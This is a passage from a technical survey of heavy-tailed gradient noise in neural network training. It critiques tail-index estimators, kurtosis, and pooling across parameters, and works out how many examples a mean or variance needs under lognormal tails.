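which needs two tables with T × T entries for a sequence of T tokens. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, report that this method saves memory traffic only when 2T² is less than the number of weights in the matrix. A 768 × 3,072 matrix meets the condition at 1,024 tokens (2.1 million against 2.4 million) but not at 2,048.

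Another way to get per-example gradient norms is to compute each example's gradient matrix for the layer, record its norm, and then add the matrices to get the ordinary gradient. The extra arithmetic doesn't grow with the sequence length, but the matrices take up about 300 MB for 32 examples and a 768 × 3,072 layer. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) describes how to keep the per-example gradients of only one layer in memory at a time. If two layers share weights, each example's gradients from both layers must be added before taking the norm.

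Gray and colleagues also found that the normalization layers alone predicted the gradient noise scale of a 111-million-parameter language model, and they measured those layers without slowing training. That result concerns averages over examples, so it does not establish that an example with an extreme gradient in the attention weights would also stand out in the normalization layers. A tail test should therefore cover all the layers of interest.

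With batch normalization, each image's loss during training depends on the other images in the batch, so a per-example gradient is not well defined. Normalizing with the stored running averages instead of the batch statistics fixes this.

### Three plots

The simplest plot shows i/n, the share of the n sampled values at or above the i-th largest value x_(i), against x_(i), with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line of slope −α, while a Gaussian drops steeply. Xie and colleagues plot the size of each gradient entry against its rank, which swaps the axes and gives a slope of −1/α.

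On a log-log plot, a lognormal's survival function bends downward slowly. With a log-variance β of 4, its slope is −0.88 at the point that 10% of values exceed, −1.33 at the point that 1% exceed and −1.68 at the point that 0.1% exceed, so over a short range the curve is hard to tell from a straight line. The far end also varies widely between samples. In nine out of ten samples of 1,000 values from this lognormal, the largest value is between 240 and 2,400 times the median.

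A quantile–quantile plot compares the sample with a particular distribution. For a Gaussian, it shows x_(i) against

q_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − (i − ½)/n),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian. Gaussian data lie close to a line with slope σ and intercept μ, and a heavy upper tail rises above it. To test for a lognormal, use log x_(i) instead. The slope of the line is then √β, which gives an estimate of the log-variance. Power-law data curve upward even on this second plot, because their logarithms have an exponential tail.

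The extreme points on a quantile–quantile plot vary a lot from sample to sample and tend to move together, so a run of points above the line can come from a single chance fluctuation. Plotting several samples of the same size from the fitted distribution alongside the data shows how much curvature chance produces.

The mean residual life plot shows how far values typically exceed a threshold u:

e(u) = average of (x − u) over all values x > u.

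The mean excess e(u) is constant for an exponential distribution and falls for a Gaussian. For a power law with α above 1, it rises along the line u/(α − 1). It also rises for a lognormal, whose variance is finite. With β = 4 and a median of 1, the lognormal's mean excess is 43 at the threshold for the top 10%, 170 for the top 1% and 535 for the top 0.1%. A rising plot is therefore evidence of a heavy tail but doesn't show that the variance is infinite. The last few points on the right are unreliable because each averages only a handful of values.

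No single tail estimator is reliable, so Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, tested gradient noise in image classifiers with quantile–quantile plots, mean residual life plots and two estimates of the tail index. All four methods indicated light tails in their networks.

### Kurtosis

Sample kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the sample mean, divided by the squared sample variance. Garg and colleagues chose it for gradient norms because it is easy to compute and doesn't assume a symmetric or stable distribution.

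The kurtosis of a sample of n numbers cannot exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), however extreme the data. Garg and colleagues computed each estimate from 64 gradients, so the kurtosis could be at most about 62, and its fourth root, which they report, at most about 2.8. The true kurtosis of a lognormal is 114 at β = 1 and about 9 million at β = 4, so a sample of 64 cannot reach either value.

For a power law with α at or below 4, the true kurtosis is infinite and the sample kurtosis grows with n. Garg and colleagues saw this growth in simulated data with α = 2. Sample kurtosis can therefore rank datasets only if they are the same size, such as equal-sized samples from successive checkpoints of one network. It can't establish whether the variance is finite.

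### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator uses only the k largest values:

1/α̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(x_(i) / x_(k+1)), summed over i = 1 to k.

If the tail is a power law with index α above a threshold u, then log(x/u) for the values above u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The average of log(x/u) over the k values above u therefore estimates 1/α, and the inverse of that average, α̂, has a standard error of about α/√k.

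Choosing k is difficult because a small k makes the estimate noisy and a large k brings in ordinary values that don't belong to the tail. A Hill plot shows α̂ for every k, and a long flat stretch supports a power law. Wang and colleagues used a version that stretches out the region of small k. They also used PLFIT, which chooses the cut-off at which a fitted power law lies closest to the data above it.

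The formula returns an index even when the data have no power-law tail. The table gives the values it approaches in very large samples.

| Values used | Power law, α = 1.5 | Lognormal, β = 4 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.5 | 1.06 | 3.1 |
| Top 1% | 1.5 | 1.48 | 5.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.81 | 7.8 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.5 | 2.09 | 10.1 |

With 100,000 examples, the top 1% is 1,000 values. From these, a researcher with lognormal data would estimate a tail index of 1.48 with a standard error of 0.05 and conclude that the variance is infinite, although every moment of a lognormal is finite. Using only the top 0.1% raises the estimate to 1.81 and the standard error to 0.18. The rise in the estimate is a warning that the conclusion may be wrong, but it is only about twice the new standard error.

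### The α-stable estimator

Some work on gradient noise uses an estimator that makes a much stronger assumption, that the noise is α-stable. A variable is α-stable if the sum of m independent copies is distributed like m^(1/α) times one copy. The index α is greater than 0 and at most 2. At 2 the distribution is Gaussian, and below 2 it has infinite variance and a power-law tail with index α. Sums of many independent values with infinite variance approach α-stable distributions, much as sums of values with finite variance approach a Gaussian. A minibatch gradient is an average over examples, so Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019) proposed α-stable distributions as a model of gradient noise in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*.

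They estimated α with a formula that Mohammadi and colleagues published in 2015. Divide K values into K₂ blocks of K₁ values each and let Y be the sum of a block. Then

1/α̂ = (average of log|Y| − average of log|X|) / log K₁.

The sum of a block of K₁ values is typically K₁^(1/α) times as large as a single value, and the formula solves this relation for α. Şimşekli and colleagues tested the formula on simulated α-stable data with 1,000 blocks of 100 values and found it accurate over a wide range of α. That test does not show how accurate the formula is on other kinds of data.

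The α-stable family contains no index above 2. For a power law with α = 3, a lognormal and a Gaussian, the estimate therefore approaches the same value, 2, as the blocks get longer. It can approach 2 very slowly from below. A Laplace distribution consists of two exponential tails back to back, and all its moments are finite. With blocks of 100 independent Laplace values, the estimate settles at 1.78, and with blocks of 1,000 it settles at 1.85. The gap closes only in proportion to 1/log K₁, so an estimate below 2 does not prove infinite variance. (The formula can also overshoot. Uniform data, with no tail at all, give 2.17 with blocks of 100, which is outside the model's range.)

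The estimator also needs values centred on zero. Gradient norms are all positive, so their block sums grow in proportion to K₁, and without centring the formula gives an index of 1 or less however heavy or light the tail is.

Karmakar and Mukherjee (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Occurrence of Heavy-Tails*, call this formula the Hill estimator, but the true Hill estimator uses only the largest values, while this one uses all of them. Readers should therefore check which formula a paper uses. Karmakar and Mukherjee applied this one to the final weights of repeated training runs. They acknowledge that its validity depends on the weights following a stable distribution, which nobody has proved for stochastic gradient descent on a neural network.

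### Pooling parameters with different scales

Şimşekli and colleagues split the training set into minibatches, subtracted the full gradient from each minibatch gradient and concatenated the resulting noise vectors. With d parameters and n/b minibatches, this gives a single sample of dn/b numbers. Its spread reflects both the variation between minibatches and the differences in scale between parameters.

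Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters and the noise in each is exactly Gaussian and independent of the others. The standard deviation is 1 for 9,900 of them and 100 for the other 100. The pooled sample has a standard deviation of about 10 and a kurtosis of 294. About 0.6% of its values lie more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. If the parameters are in random order, the α-stable estimator with blocks of 100 gives an index of about 1.2. About a third of the blocks contain no noisy parameter and have sums of magnitude around 10, while the rest have sums of magnitude 100 or more.

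None of this makes a gradient harder to estimate. Averaged over 400 minibatches, the gradient of a low-noise parameter has a standard error of 0.05, and that of a high-noise parameter has a standard error of 5. Each is a twentieth of that gradient's standard deviation, and the usual 95% confidence interval is correct for both. The same tail-index estimator gives 2 when applied to one parameter's gradient across minibatches.

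A smoother spread of scales can also look like a power law. If the p-th of 10,000 parameters has Gaussian noise with standard deviation (10,000/p)^(2/3), the scales run from 1 to 464. Between 10 and 100, the log–log plot of the pooled sample's survival function has a slope of about −1.5, which is the slope of a power law with infinite variance. That slope comes entirely from how the scales vary across parameters.

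Correlation between parameters can also bias the estimator. If the entries in a block rise and fall together, their sum grows in proportion to K₁ instead of √K₁, which pushes the index towards 1. This may be why Garg and colleagues got an index of 1.1 instead of the correct 2 for low-rank Gaussian vectors, whose entries all depend on a few shared random numbers.

Şimşekli and colleagues also checked whether the noise is α-stable. They estimated α on one third of the sample, added the other two thirds together term by term, and estimated α again on the sums. They repeated this with quarters, adding three of them, and accepted stability if the estimates differed by no more than about 0.05. Gaussian noise pooled across parameters can pass this test. If the split pairs up entries of the same parameter, each sum is Gaussian with √2 times that parameter's standard deviation, so the mixture keeps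 its shape and the estimated α stays the same.

One can avoid the problem by testing each parameter separately across examples or minibatches, as Xie and colleagues did, or by dividing each parameter's noise by its own standard deviation before pooling. Testing the norms of the noise vectors also works, because each vector contributes a single number. In the network with two scales, the squared norm varies by only about 14% between minibatches.

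Another method is to project the noise vectors onto random directions and test each projection for Gaussianity. Garg and colleagues point out that this test cannot measure how heavy a tail is and that it also rejects light-tailed distributions such as the uniform. Each projection is a weighted sum of the noise in many parameters, so it can also hide a heavy tail that affects only a few of them.

### Lognormal or power law?

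A finite sample often cannot settle whether a heavy tail is lognormal or a power law, even when it is very large. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, simulated a case where they knew the answer. They ran stochastic gradient descent on a regression with one weight W, a step size of ½ and one example per step:

W_(k+1) = (1 − ½X_k²) W_k − ½X_k Y_k,

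where X_k and Y_k are independent standard Gaussians. The population is the weight over training steps. Each step multiplies the weight by a random factor, which occasionally exceeds 1 in size, and theory shows that in the long run the weight has a power-law tail with α of about 2.90.

Their software estimated the tail index as 2.95 ± 0.06 from 10 million steps, and this interval contained the true index. But a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under two fitted models, did not reject a lognormal tail.

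A lognormal fitted only to the tail can match a power law almost exactly. On log-log axes, the slope of a lognormal density changes by 1/β for each unit of log x, where β is the variance of log x. With β = 100 and a suitably low median, the slope goes from −2.90 to only −2.92 over a tenfold range of x. Such a lognormal would describe the full data set very badly, but the test uses only the values above the cut-off. Visible curvature in the tail can therefore count against a power law, but the test can hardly ever rule out a lognormal, even when the data truly follow a power law.

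A test that fails to reject a distribution doesn't prove it either. Xie and colleagues counted a sample as power-law if the greatest gap between its cumulative distribution and the fitted one was below 0.043, the limit for a test at the 5% level. A lognormal with a large β could pass too. (Their text states the rule for their Gaussian test backwards. Their table follows the usual rule, in which a p-value below 0.05 rejects the Gaussian.)

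The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters most for values beyond the largest one observed. Under a power law with α = 1.5, a value ten times larger is about 32 times rarer, however far out one goes. Under a lognormal, that factor grows with each further tenfold increase.

### What "infinite variance" means

Any finite dataset has a finite variance, so "infinite variance" describes either a model of the process that produced the examples or an approximation that holds over the relevant range of sample sizes.

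For a power law with α = 1.5, the sample variance typically grows like n^(1/3), so a thousand times more data gives a variance about ten times larger. The sample variance of a lognormal with β = 4 also grows at first, because half of the lognormal's mean square comes from values that occur about once in 32,000 draws. It usually keeps rising until the sample is well beyond that size and then settles, whereas the power law's sample variance never settles. Calculating the variance on nested samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples therefore shows whether it has settled by the sample size in use, which can't be determined from a fitted index alone.

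## What measurements of gradient tails have found

Published measurements of gradient tails range from almost Gaussian to infinite variance. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different distributions. Most measured variation across the entries of a single gradient or across minibatches drawn at fixed weights. Few measured variation across individual examples, although the tail over examples determines how far to trust an average over them.

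### The first measurements

The dispute began when Şimşekli and colleagues estimated tail indices below 2, which would mean infinite variance, for the gradient noise of fully connected and convolutional image classifiers. But they pooled the noise of all parameters, so differences in scale between parameters could have produced those values.

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2020), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, measured the length of the gradient noise vector for each minibatch. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, the lengths were distributed much as they would be under Gaussian noise. For BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, the distribution had a long right tail. Many later papers on optimizers cite this result as evidence that heavy-tailed noise is more typical of language than of images.

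*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* suggests that Zipf's law may explain the difference. A few words make up much of any text, and most words are rare. Suppose a word accounts for one token in 100,000 and each minibatch holds 32 sequences of 512 tokens. The word occurs in about 15% of minibatches. If the network has separate input and output embeddings (the vectors that represent each word), the gradient of the word's input embedding is exactly zero in the other 85%. The gradients of such parameters have heavy tails over minibatches even if no sequence has an unusually large gradient overall.

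In *Neural Gradients Are Near-Lognormal* (2020), Chmiel, Ben-Uri and colleagues studied the derivatives of the loss with respect to each layer's outputs, which the backward pass computes before the weight gradients. They found that a lognormal distribution fit the entries within a layer well. A lognormal has finite variance, so their result conflicts with a literal reading of the α-stable model. But the entries of one layer come from different units, positions and images, so the fit is weak evidence about how much the derivatives vary from one image to the next.

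Garg and colleagues came closer to measuring a tail over examples. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience and then updates the policy on it several times. Gradient norms grew more heavy-tailed as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The researchers traced the tails mainly to two factors that multiply each sample's gradient. One is the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, which becomes large when the old policy rarely chose the action. The other is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than average. Each kurtosis estimate used only 64 gradients, so the estimates support the trend over training but not any particular tail index.

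Wang and colleagues found light tails in image classifiers with all four of their methods. This agreed with the ResNet-50 result and contradicted Şimşekli and colleagues' claim of infinite variance in image classifiers. By 2021, there was also evidence of heavy tails in a language model and in reinforcement learning.

### Parameters or minibatches: the Xie reconciliation

To explain the conflict, Xie and colleagues arranged their frozen-weight gradients in a table. Each column is a single minibatch gradient, so its entries vary over parameters. Each row contains one parameter's gradients across 5,000 minibatches, so its variation is gradient noise in the strict sense.

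For the untrained LeNet on CIFAR-10, 81.8% of columns passed as power laws and only 0.3% as Gaussian, while 66.8% of rows passed as Gaussian. Training changed these results only moderately, with 69.2% of columns passing as power laws and 56.6% of rows as Gaussian afterward. Results on MNIST were similar.

On this account, both measurements were valid. Şimşekli and colleagues found a heavy tail across parameters, and their critics found nearly Gaussian noise across minibatches. Xie and colleagues also object that the earlier work studied the gradient itself instead of its difference from the full gradient. That objection is weaker, since Şimşekli and colleagues did subtract the full gradient. Pooling over parameters is enough to explain the heavy tail they found.

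As the gradient is averaged over more images, the noise in each parameter becomes more Gaussian, but the tail of the distribution of gradient values across parameters hardly changes. The figures below are for the untrained LeNet on MNIST.

| Images per minibatch | Rows that pass as Gaussian | Rows that pass as power law | Columns that pass as power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 0.067% | 90.6% |
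| 10 | 28.5% | 0.25% | 65.3% |
| 30 | 50.9% | 0.16% | 68.9% |
| 100 | 65.1% | 0.079% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 75.5% | 0.041% | 90.6% |

Averaging 1,000 images did not thin the heavy tail in the columns. It should have if a few extreme images had caused the tail, so this is good evidence that the tail reflects fixed differences in scale between parameters.

Xie and colleagues trace those differences to the covariance matrix of the gradient. Its k-th largest eigenvalue, the variance in the k-th noisiest direction, is roughly proportional to k^(−s), with s about 1.3 for LeNet. If this held for the 5,000 largest eigenvalues and the rest were negligible, the ten noisiest directions would carry about 60% of the total variance. A Gaussian vector with such a covariance can have very uneven entries without being heavy-tailed over examples. The spectrum was similar when they trained the network on randomly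 shuffled labels (s was 1.37, compared with 1.30 for the correct labels), so the pattern does not depend on a minority of mislabelled or difficult images.

### How far the tests support it

A test at the 5% level should pass about 95% of Gaussian samples, so LeNet's 66.8% pass rate means that at least a quarter of its parameters had non-Gaussian noise. For ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, between 93.1% and 93.5% of parameters passed, before and after training, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

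The Gaussian test used 100 randomly chosen values per parameter. If one minibatch in 1,000 produces an extreme gradient, a random sample of 100 will include such a minibatch less than 10% of the time. Passing the test therefore rules out frequent outliers but is only weak evidence against rare ones.

The power-law test used the 1,000 largest values in each row or column. In a column, these are the top 1.6% of LeNet's 62,006 parameters, but in a row they are the top 20% of 5,000 minibatches. A distribution that follows a power law only in its top 1% can therefore fail the test as a row and is more likely to pass as a column. A row passes if its distance from the fitted power law is at most 0.043. By my calculation, a Gaussian's distance would be roughly 0.05 to 0.09. The average distances for LeNet's rows were between 0.18 and 0.65, so light tails alone can't explain them.

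The limit of 0.043 is too high for the columns because it assumes a curve chosen in advance. Xie and colleagues fitted the exponent to the same 1,000 values that they tested, which pulls the curve towards the data and lowers the correct 5% limit to about 0.034. The average column distance exceeded 0.034 in three of the four LeNet settings (0.0355, 0.0401 and 0.0381) and was 0.0330 in the fourth. The entries of a gradient are clearly heavy-tailed, but a pure power law only approximates their distribution.

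Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum (2024) dispute the Gaussian half of the account in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They let the noise differ between parameters and still found that an α-stable distribution fitted better than a Gaussian. The α-stable family includes the Gaussian, so it can always fit a sample at least as well. A better fit shows that the noise is not exactly Gaussian, as the LeNet results also show, but not whether its variance is infinite.

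### Language models in 2026

The results on images may not hold for language models, and Xie and colleagues leave large transformers to future work. Several papers from 2026 measure gradient tails in language models, mostly to justify noise assumptions in theorems about optimizers.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* trained nanoGPT, a compact open-source GPT model, on C4, a large collection of web text. It plotted the noise across minibatches at initialisation for each of a few randomly chosen parameters. The quantile–quantile plots bent away from the Gaussian line in the direction of heavy tails. Differences in scale between parameters cannot have produced the curvature, because each plot covers one parameter. However, the sample of parameters is small, and the plots do not distinguish infinite variance from a lognormal or even an exponential tail. The paper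 also used the α-stable estimator, which can return values below 2 in all three cases.

Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, estimate a tail index of about 1.5 from optimizer performance, without fitting a tail. They trained a 70-million-parameter model with the Pythia architecture on 1.4 billion tokens of educational web text, using nine versions of an optimizer. Each version measures the size of a weight update with a different norm, labelled by a number r. Their theory predicts that performance improves as r rises to about p/(p − 1), then levels off or gets worse. Here p is the highest order of moment that the noise is assumed to have.

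Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, fell from 40.18 at r = 2 to 34.51 at r = 3, then more slowly to 33.54 at r = 4 and 33.02 at r = 8. The later drops exceed the differences between random seeds, which were only 0.01 to 0.13. Taking r = 3 as the turning point gives p = 1.5, but r = 4 would give 1.33 and r = 8 would give 1.14. The preference for larger r could also come from the shape of the loss surface rather than from noise. The experiment is compatible with a tail index of 1.5 but does not measure it.

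Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, used much smaller minibatches, so their gradients are closer to those of single examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, and a related vision-language model on yes/no questions about medical images from SLAKE. Both were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. At five checkpoints, they held all weights fixed, divided the training set into minibatches of four, and measured the distance between each minibatch gradient and the full gradient. This gave 1,239 distances per checkpoint for OpenBookQA and 420 for SLAKE.

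The histograms have a peak and a long right tail. Sahin and colleagues fitted a model in which the squared distance follows a one-sided stable distribution with an index restricted to between 0.2 and 0.98. The distance then has a tail index twice as large, between 0.4 and 1.96. Every value in that range means infinite variance, so the fit could not have produced a finite variance.

| Step | OpenBookQA: tail index of the distance | SLAKE: tail index of the distance |
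|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 1,250 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| 3,750 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 5,000 | 1.67 | 1.94 |

Four of the ten fits are at the lower bound of the search, which usually means the model does not suit the data. Five have an index below 1, which would make even the average distance infinite. This contradicts the paper's assumption that the noise has a finite moment of some order above 1. The fitting procedure also gives extra weight to the tallest bar of the histogram, so the peak influences the index more than the extreme values do.

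Such a histogram can have a long right tail even if the gradients don't follow a power law. Suppose 8% of the questions have large gradients of similar size, because the model gets them wrong, and the rest have gradients near zero. About 72% of four-question minibatches then contain no large gradient and form a peak near zero, while the others spread out to the right. Every gradient in this example is bounded, so the variance is finite. The data do show that, at this batch size, a few minibatch gradients lie much further from the full gradient than is typical.

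### Noise that grows with the gradient

Several of the 2026 papers also drop the assumption that the noise has the same size throughout training. In the nanoGPT experiments, the researchers compared the size of the noise with the size of the gradient for single parameters and for whole weight matrices, using an attention layer at step 0 and at step 4,000. In both cases the noise grew roughly in proportion to the gradient. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, build the same relation into their theory. They assume that the average p-th power of the noise is at most

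σ_0^p + σ_1^p · (size of the full gradient)^p,

for some p above 1 and at most 2. The first term is a constant floor and the second grows with the gradient.

A one-weight regression shows where the relation comes from. Let the input x be a standard Gaussian and the target y = w*x + ε, where ε is independent noise with variance s². With half the squared error as the loss, the full gradient at weight w is G = w − w*. The gradient of one example differs from it by

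G(x² − 1) − xε,

which has variance 2G² + s². Far from the best weight, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 times the gradient. Near the best weight, it settles at s. Here every moment of the noise is finite, so noise that scales with the gradient is a separate matter from noise with a heavy tail.

Where the noise is proportional to the gradient G, the relative error of a minibatch average stays constant. For example, a minibatch of 32 examples has a standard error of about 25% of G, whether G is 10 or 1,000. Near the optimum, the noise no longer shrinks with G, so the relative error grows without limit as G approaches zero.

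Gradient noise pooled over training steps can also be heavy-tailed because its scale changes from step to step. Suppose the noise is exactly Gaussian at every step, but its standard deviation is ten times larger at one step in 20. The pooled noise then has a kurtosis of about 42, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Tail-index estimates from gradients recorded during training will include this effect unless researchers freeze the weights or divide each step's noise by its standard deviation.

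Sahin and colleagues measured the noise at 50 checkpoints from fine-tuning, averaging the distance over groups of 32 minibatches. The average was larger at checkpoints whose weights were further from their final values. The furthest checkpoints came from the first few updates, so the plot also shows that noise declined during training. It cannot separate the effects of position, training time and gradient size.

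### What this implies for single examples

Most of these results concern minibatches, and averaging changes some tails more than others. If single examples follow a power law with α between 1 and 2, the average of b examples has the same index and still has infinite variance. Extreme values become rarer by a factor of about b^(α − 1), which is 10 for α = 1.5 and b = 100. A test on 100 minibatch averages would then usually reject a Gaussian. The ResNet-18 result is therefore fairly strong evidence that single-image gradients do not have infinite variance for most of that network's parameters.

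Heavy tails with finite variance are much easier to miss, because averaging b independent examples divides the excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) by b. Suppose the gradient of one weight in an image classifier has a random sign and a lognormal size with log-variance 1. Its kurtosis over single images is about 55, and 2.3% of images contribute half of the mean square. In averages of 100 images, the kurtosis is only about 3.5, and a normality test on 100 such averages would usually fail to detect that they are not Gaussian.

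The most direct evidence on single examples comes from the LeNet results for one image per minibatch. Only 12.6% of parameters passed the Gaussian test, and almost none passed the power-law test. Xie and colleagues suggest that noise at small batch sizes may have properties that neither family captures. One such property could be a spike at zero, since a weight has no gradient on any image that leaves its unit inactive. Even with 1,000 images per minibatch, a quarter of the parameters failed the Gaussian test. Some of those parameters may have a nonzero gradient for only about one image in 1,000, so a typical minibatch would contain one such image or none.

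That experiment used an untrained network and tested each parameter separately. The tail of the per-example gradient norm could look quite different after training, when most examples have small errors and a few still have large ones. Settling the question for a language model would require freezing a trained checkpoint and recording the gradient norms of perhaps 100,000 single sequences, which none of the studies above did.

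## How many examples a mean or a variance needs

The number of examples an average needs depends on how widely the values spread relative to their mean. For a lognormal quantity, the log-variance β alone determines this spread. The k-th moment is exp(kμ + k²β/2), so the mean is m = e^(μ + β/2), the mean square is e^β · m² and the variance is (e^β − 1) · m². Dividing the standard error σ/√n by the mean gives

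relative standard error = √((e^β − 1)/n).

The parameter μ cancels because it only sets the unit of measurement. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 100(e^β − 1) independent examples.

| β | Relative standard error with 1,000 examples | Examples for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 170 |
| 2 | 8% | 640 |
| 3 | 14% | 1,900 |
| 5 | 38% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 470% | 2.2 million |

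The β in this formula must be that of the population being averaged. In the random ReLU networks discussed earlier, averaging the squared gain over weight draws would need about 170 draws at depth 50 and width 256, and 15,000 at depth 100 and width 100. An average over inputs at fixed weights may need far fewer, because the inputs share much of the gain. Squaring a quantity also multiplies its β by four. If per-example gradient norms have β = 1, their mean needs 170 examples, while the mean of their squares, which largely determines the gradient noise, needs 5,400.

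A small pilot sample is enough to estimate β, the variance of the logarithms. With 200 examples, the estimate has a standard error of 10%. If the estimate is 5, the true value is probably between 4.5 and 5.5, and the sample size needed for a 10% standard error in the mean is probably between 9,000 and 24,000. This assumes that the data stay lognormal far beyond the largest value in the pilot sample, which 200 examples can't confirm.

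### Why small samples usually come out too low

The average of positive numbers cannot be more than 100% too low, so a relative standard error of 470% must come from a few samples whose means are many times too high. Most of the other samples have means that are too low.

At β = 10, values above e^(μ + β) contribute half of the expected total but occur only about once in 1,300 draws. A sample of 1,000 contains none of them 46% of the time. The means of those samples average half the true mean, while the means of the other samples average 1.4 times the true mean. A single sample's mean is more likely to be below the true mean than above it.

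The next table gives the share of the true mean that comes from values common enough to appear at least once in n draws on average. It is a rough guide to the result of an ordinary sample with no unusually large value.

| Sample size n | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 54% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 80% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 93% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98% | 86% |

Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, derived a formula for the shortfall while studying electric currents through thin insulating layers. They looked for the most likely value of the sample mean, the peak of its distribution, and found that it is about

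m · (1 + (e^β − 1)/n)^(−3/2).

At β = 1, the formula gives a value 21% below the true mean for 10 examples and 1.5% below it for 170. It is accurate to within about 30% for β up to 1.6. For a broader lognormal, the largest value dominates the total of a small sample, and the formula becomes inaccurate.

Romeo and colleagues also found that more data can at first make the sample mean's most likely value harder to pin down. When β is above ½, the peak of the sample mean's distribution gets lower and broader until n reaches roughly 1.5(e^β − 1), because larger samples begin to include the rare values. Very small samples can therefore have similar means because they all miss those values.

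### When the estimate reaches the right order of magnitude

The standard error is an average over all possible samples, including the few with enormous errors. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) instead works out how large a sample must be before its mean is usually of the right size. It does this for importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another.

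Their result applies to any average of positive values. Let ρ(x) = x/m, so that ρ averages 1 over the population. Multiplying each example's probability by ρ gives a second distribution, in which an example with ten times the value is ten times as likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is here the average of log ρ under the second distribution:

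L = average of ρ log ρ over the population.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a sample of about e^L is both necessary and sufficient when log ρ stays close to its average under the second distribution. With n = e^(L + t) examples, the expected relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ρ > L + t/2).

With only e^(L − t) examples, the probability that the sample mean reaches half the true mean is at most e^(−t/2) + 2P(log ρ ≤ L − t/2). The probabilities inside these bounds are taken under the second distribution.

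For a lognormal, multiplying the probabilities by x moves the mean of log x from μ to μ + β and leaves its variance at β. Under this reweighted distribution, log ρ = log x − μ − β/2 has mean L = β/2 and standard deviation √β. The critical sample size is therefore around e^(β/2), which is 12 at β = 5 and 148 at β = 10. This is only a rough estimate, because the margin in the exponent is of order √β. At β = 10, one standard deviation either way gives a range from 6 to 3,500.

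At β = 10, values that occur at least once in 148 draws account for about 24% of the true mean, so the mean of an ordinary sample of 148 has the right order of magnitude but is several times too low. Reaching a root-mean-square error of 10% takes far more draws, 2.2 million, partly because the accuracy is higher and partly because this error depends on the mean square. Half of the mean square comes from values above e^(μ + 2β), which at β = 10 occur about once in 8 billion draws. Values common enough to appear in a sample of 2.2 million account for only 8% of it. Most samples of that size have an error well below 10%, but a few very bad ones raise the root-mean-square error to 10%.

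*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) compares the two criteria. The mean-squared relative error of the sample mean equals the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, divided by n. The KL divergence never exceeds log(1 + χ²). For a lognormal, the KL divergence is β/2 and log(1 + χ²) is β, so the KL criterion gives a sample size of e^(β/2) and the χ² criterion gives e^β.

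The two criteria do not always differ. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) applies both to methods for estimating the probability of very rare events, and both give the same growth in sample size as the event becomes rarer. For lognormal activations or gradients, the sample mean is almost meaningless with fewer than e^(β/2) samples. A researcher who needs an accurate mean should plan with the standard-error formula.

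### The variance needs far more data

The sample variance is itself an average, of squared distances from the mean. These squared distances have variance (K − 1)σ⁴, where K is the kurtosis, so the relative standard error of the sample variance is about √((K − 1)/n). For a lognormal,

K = e^(4β) + 2e^(3β) + 3e^(2β) − 3.

| Data | Kurtosis | Examples for a 10% standard error on the variance |
|---|---|---|
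| Gaussian | 3 | 200 |
| Lognormal, β = 1 | 114 | 11,300 |
| Lognormal, β = 5 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^10 |
| Lognormal, β = 10 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^19 |

Normalization layers often estimate variances from small samples. With 32 independent values, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of 25% if the values are Gaussian and 190% if they are lognormal with β = 1. The standard deviation is less sensitive because taking the square root halves small relative errors. Estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% still takes about 2,800 examples at β = 1, compared with 50 for Gaussian data.

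Like the mean, the variance estimate reaches the right order of magnitude with far fewer examples than the table lists. The square of a lognormal is a lognormal with log-variance 4β, so the KL criterion gives e^(2β) examples, or about 22,000 at β = 5. That is still more than the 15,000 that give the mean a standard error of 10%.

The reported standard error is therefore usually too small as well. At β = 5 and n = 15,000, the true relative standard error is 10%, but an ordinary sample gives roughly 6%, because the values common enough to appear in it contribute only about a quarter of the mean square.

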